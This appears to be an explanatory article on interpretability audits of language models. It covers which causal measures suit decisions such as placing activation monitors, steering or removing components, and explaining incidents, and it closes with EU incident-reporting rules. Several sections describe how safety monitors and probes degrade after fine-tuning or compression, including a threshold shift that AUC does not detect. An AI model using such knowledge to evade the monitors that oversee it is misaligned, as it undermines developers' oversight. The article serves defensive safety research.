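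*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar result for hazardous biology, where nearly all the lost performance returned within 200 training steps and none of the methods tested was robust. It suggests that developers who keep control of their models save the change in weights that produced the unlearning and add it again after each round of fine-tuning. This doesn't protect a model whose weights have been released, because anyone can fine-tune a copy without adding the change back.

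## Which measure suits which safety decision?

Developers may use an audit not only to repair a model but also to watch for a behaviour, explain an incident to a regulator, or decide that a component needs no further attention. These decisions depend on different questions, and for some of them neither the direct nor the total effect is the right measure.

### Placing a monitor

A monitor is a program, often a simple probe, that reads a model's activations as it runs and raises an alarm if they predict unsafe behaviour. Its developer needs to find where in the model the activations best predict that behaviour, by measuring how accurate probes are on new examples. A common score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The activations don't have to cause the behaviour to be useful for monitoring.

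Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for reading a concept with the best ones for steering towards it, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They searched along a family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes of text, such as true and false answers, Σ measures how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class.

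Suppose the mean difference between the classes is (2, 1), with variances of 4 and 0.25 in the two dimensions. With λ at zero, the formula gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). A good probe therefore relies mostly on the second dimension, where the classes overlap less, even though their means differ more in the first.

To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength in each direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference. When they checked across layers, they found the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An auditor who chooses a monitor by its causal effect may therefore get a worse monitor.

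The best layer for detecting a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in models that handle text, sound and images. In a model with 28 layers, their probe worked best in the last one. Adding a "joy" direction there raised a separate classifier's joy score for the model's text by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it in four earlier layers raised the score by 0.55.

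That ratio overstates the importance of depth, because it compares four layers with one. Steering at a single layer about two thirds of the way through gave 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. The result is still plausible, because a change in the last layer can affect the next token only directly. The best layer for steering does not always come before the best layer for probing, since the order was reversed in another of the paper's models.

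### Changing the model

A developer who plans to remove or steer a component needs to know how the model will behave after its other components respond to the change. The total effect measures this, provided that the auditor tests the exact change the developer will make. The direct effect leaves out those responses, so it may show an improvement that later components would cancel.

In a steering experiment in *Stories in Space* (2026), probes detected the intended change in the steered layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest another possible reason. *Stories in Space* steered with a probe's weights, which may be a poor choice for steering.

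An average total effect can also mislead. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. Admissions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. A developer who tested only the first group would expect far too much from the method.

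Neither the direct nor the total effect reliably predicts the best place to make a lasting edit to the weights, so the developer has to try several edits and test each one with reworded questions and after some retraining.

### Explaining one incident

An incident report has to explain one output, so the auditor should start from the run that produced it. Direct effects show which components contributed directly to the unsafe answer in that run. Path patching, or ablation with the backup components frozen, can then trace what activated them. Total effects alone could miss a component that was entirely responsible for the answer, because a backup could have produced the same answer without it.

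Even for a single action, "Why did the model do this?" can be too vague. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation justified the cancellation, but the reservation number came from the customer's request. An auditor might ask about either, and a single ranking of the most important steps would mix the two answers.

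Liu and colleagues compiled 1,396 questions of four types: the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of an earlier failure, and the source of an unsafe action. Their method uses small separate models to rank the earlier steps by relevance to the question. To test it, they changed the question while keeping the action and its history the same. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the position of the correct step, so a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vaguer one, and 0.36 with a question of another type. Because they had chosen pairs of questions with different correct answers, these results show that the method responds to the question, but they don't show how often two questions need different traces.

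The full system found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model tested. It was right on 94.8% of questions about unsafe actions but only 36.5% of questions about where a value came from. When it got the origin of a value wrong, it had often chosen a later step that repeated the value. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer thought another source was also plausible.

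Liu and colleagues caution that their traces describe the visible history of an action and do not establish what caused it inside the model. An auditor who studies components needs to be equally specific about whether they are looking for the component that recognised a dangerous topic, the one that wrote "Sure" or the one that failed to trigger a refusal.

### Declaring a component harmless

To clear a component of blame, an auditor has to show that it does not contribute to the behaviour on any input the model is likely to receive, including hostile ones, and that it would not start to contribute if another component changed. No single measure is enough, so the auditor needs direct and total effects close to zero, tests that insert the component's output into harmless runs, and joint ablations with other components it may interact with, all across a wide range of inputs.

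*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows why the inputs matter. It describes a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters whose two heads seemed interchangeable in ordinary tests. A slope-based method would remove one of them because its slope was close to zero. Without that head, accuracy stayed at 100% under the weakest of three levels of hostile interference but fell to 90% under the other two. Without the other head, accuracy stayed at 100% at all three levels. A component can therefore seem dispensable until someone attacks the model, though the small loss and tiny model make this weak evidence about language models.

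Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much of the model they searched. For example, an auditor might report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, but should not claim that none exists.

### After fine-tuning or compression

Developers often fine-tune a model after an audit, or compress it by quantization, which stores its weights at lower precision. The audit's findings may no longer hold after either change, so it is safest for the auditor to repeat the measurement on the new model.

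In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update. Quantization lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases, while different kinds of fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the most robust. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning did more damage than quantization, although the average loss in a model with 7 billion parameters was never more than 1.2 points.

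Compression can still change a model in ways that a similarity score hides. Researchers often compare a direction before and after compression by its cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are identical. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that even two estimates from the same model differ by chance. For a direction estimated from two classes of prompts, the expected similarity between two halves of the data is about

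1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where n is the number of prompts per class, d the number of dimensions, and ρ the distance between the classes relative to the spread within them. With n = 89, ρ = 61.3 and d = 1,536, κ is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982.

Varshney tested the refusal direction in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 4-bit compression, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.965. This was lower than the 0.980 similarity between directions computed from two halves of the data in the compressed model, so the direction had moved. After 8-bit compression, the similarity to the original was 0.9999. Varshney recommends describing such a result as "no detected movement" rather than preservation, because the test could not detect changes smaller than about 0.01.

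A monitor can also fail while its AUC stays the same. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, doesn't change, but the alarm threshold is now wrong. In a simulation by Varshney, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55% with no change in AUC.

A working monitor is also weak evidence that a component's effects are unchanged. Varshney cites an earlier study in which 4-bit compression lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points and probes detected the damage poorly. Anthropic found that features' causal effects often changed during post-training. An auditor therefore has to repeat the ablations before reusing a finding about direct or total effects.

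### The six decisions compared

| Decision | Question | What to measure | Likely mistake with the wrong measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a monitor | Where do activations best predict the behaviour? | Accuracy on new examples at the chosen alarm threshold | Ranking by causal effect gives a weaker detector |
| Remove or steer a component | Will this change stop the behaviour? | Total effect of that exact change | A direct effect ignores backups |
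| Edit the weights | Which edit works and lasts? | Trial edits, tested with new wording and retraining | A total effect leads to the part that retrieves knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place |
| Explain an incident | What produced this output? | Direct effects in the original run, traced back to earlier components | A total effect misses a cause that has a backup |
| Clear a component | Could it contribute in any likely conditions? | Direct, total and joint effects, plus insertion, on varied inputs | A single zero clears a real cause or an idle backup |
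| Reuse a finding after an update | Is it true of the new model? | The original measurement, repeated | A similarity score hides a changed effect |

Three of these questions have different answers in the four-part model. In that model, U switches on A, B takes over if A is off, C subtracts a third of A's output, and the margin for the unsafe answer is 2.

An auditor explaining the incident should name A, because only A directly contributed to the unsafe answer. A complete explanation would also include U, which activated A.

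A developer who wants to stop the behaviour could remove either U or both A and B. Removing A alone would not work. The choice depends on side effects. U detects danger, so refusals on other prompts may rely on it. If they do, removing A and B would be safer.

B is not harmless, even though its direct and total effects are both zero and it played no part in the incident. B can maintain the unsafe answer once A is gone.

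### A total effect of zero

There is a reasonable argument for clearing a component if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Developers care about what the model does, and they have thousands of other components to investigate. A direct effect can also be a false alarm, because some components add an amount to the output that a later component subtracts.

But A also has a total effect of zero, and it supplied the unsafe answer's whole lead. Other standard scores would miss it too. Barez and colleagues define

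necessity = 1 − M(component ablated) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(intact model),

where M measures the behaviour. With the margin as M, A's necessity is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Its sufficiency is 0/2 = 0, because A does nothing without U. An auditor who trusted these scores would clear the component that wrote the answer.

The argument for clearing A also depends on the rest of the model staying the same. If later training removed B, A would become decisive. Even a component whose output is always cancelled by another could become dangerous if an update weakened the cancellation. A total effect of zero therefore supports only the conclusion that removing this component alone would not have helped on the inputs tested.

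### A large direct effect

A large direct effect makes it more likely that removing a component will help, because self-repair is usually partial. Removing the heads that Yin and colleagues had chosen by a direct measure reduced harmful answers.

The direct effect only predicts what removing a component would do, and the four-part model shows how badly wrong that prediction can be. The component may also be useful for harmless requests, which its direct effect on one unsafe answer does not measure. Ablating the component takes only one more run per prompt when the outcome is a single token, so an auditor has little excuse for recommending removal based on the direct effect alone.

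### False accusations and false clearances

A false accusation blames a component that did not contribute, and a false clearance passes one that did. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability *p* that the component contributes. Clearing it has the lower expected cost only if

p < cost of false accusation / (cost of false accusation + cost of false clearance).

If a false clearance would be 99 times as bad as a false accusation, the auditor should clear the component only when *p* is below 1%.

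When the possible harm is severe, an auditor should risk blaming a component that played no part in the unsafe behaviour rather than risk clearing one that did. Criminal courts prefer to risk acquitting the guilty because punishing an innocent person is unjust, but that reason does not apply to an audit because a component cannot suffer an injustice.

False accusations can still do harm. Deleting a component that doesn't cause the behaviour may damage useful abilities, and deleting one that suppresses it makes the behaviour worse. If a false accusation ends the investigation, the real cause is falsely cleared and stays in the model.

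A large search will almost certainly flag some features wrongly. In Wu and Che's library of 65,536 features, a test that wrongly flagged 1% would produce about 655 false leads. Wu and Che therefore require more evidence than a feature being active on a prompt. The model under audit must also make substantial use of the feature, or the feature must match the difference in behaviour, or intervening on it must change the behaviour.

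The evidence an auditor needs depends on the decision being made. A large direct effect is enough to justify testing a component further or putting it on a watch list, since mistakes there do little harm. Deleting the component requires evidence that this stops the unsafe behaviour and preserves the model's other abilities. Clearing a component for use in a dangerous setting should require the most evidence.

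### What an audit report should state

A statement that a head "causes" unsafe answers depends so much on the method that it is close to useless without details. The report should state which outcome the auditor measured, such as a margin, a probability or the share of harmful answers, and the baseline, meaning the original run and the replacement used for each ablation. It should also state which components the auditor held fixed, whether the ablations were single or joint, and which inputs the auditor tested.

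For the four-part model, a short report could read as follows:

We tested only one prompt, a dangerous one, and measured the margin for the unsafe answer, which was 2 in the original run. Setting A's output to zero and letting the other parts change in response left the margin at 2. The same change lowered it to −1 when we held B and C at their original outputs. Setting A and B to zero together lowered it to 0.

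This shows that A produced the answer, that removing A would not have prevented that answer, and that nobody knows whether the result applies to other prompts.

Published research often doesn't state such details. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten well-known interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measurement to support a causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Half treated a good score on a test, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

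The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person classified the papers, so the result cannot show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also had two people classify 30 papers, who again found no such section. But they worked from abstracts and basic details about each paper, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text.

Counting sections may also be too formal a test. Lin and Liu fault one of the ten papers, the 2022 study that discovered the name movers, for not considering whether patching might activate parallel circuits. That seems harsh, since the study's researchers ablated the name movers and described the backups that took over.

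Lin and Liu's proposal is sensible even if the survey is weak. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. Researchers can measure a total effect in a network exactly, so the measurement needs few assumptions. The assumptions matter when a researcher concludes from a fall in the margin that a component is the mechanism. Lin and Liu note that an ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the information over many components, rather than because the information is absent.

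### What the EU requires after a serious incident

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require signatories to report serious incidents. The European Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

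A report must describe the chain of events that "directly or indirectly" led to the incident. It must also include a root cause analysis, covering the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. In the Code, "directly or indirectly" refers to the route from the model to the harm, not routes between components.

The contributing factors must include the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a company may add internal components but does not have to. A factor can also have "contributed" without being necessary, so a company could name A even though the answer would have been the same without it. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on a separate category, high-risk AI systems, is similarly flexible about certainty, covering incidents that caused or were likely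 to have caused a serious harm.

Existing methods can supply much of the required minimum. A company can rerun the incident with a different input, or with a safeguard restored, and see whether the output changes. This requires the exact prompt, any tool results and the same version of the model. The Code says this information may be lost by the time a company learns of an incident, and requires companies to keep track of it beforehand. For an agent that took many steps, Liu and colleagues' method could suggest a chain of events, but at its current accuracy a person would have to check each link.

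The internal part is harder because direct effects and ablations can support a statement about which components produced a particular token, but they cannot yet fully explain a long series of actions. The Code allows for such gaps, since companies report to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet know. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to hide an uncertain finding.

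The deadlines leave time for a careful investigation. A company whose model was involved in an incident must send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. The first report does not have to include the root cause analysis. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and the full analysis no later than 60 days after resolving the incident.

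An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to correct the harm where possible and to deal with the related risks. A company may therefore choose and install a repair before it has to fully explain the cause. If the repair stops the unsafe output in testing, the company may feel little pressure to find out whether a backup remains.
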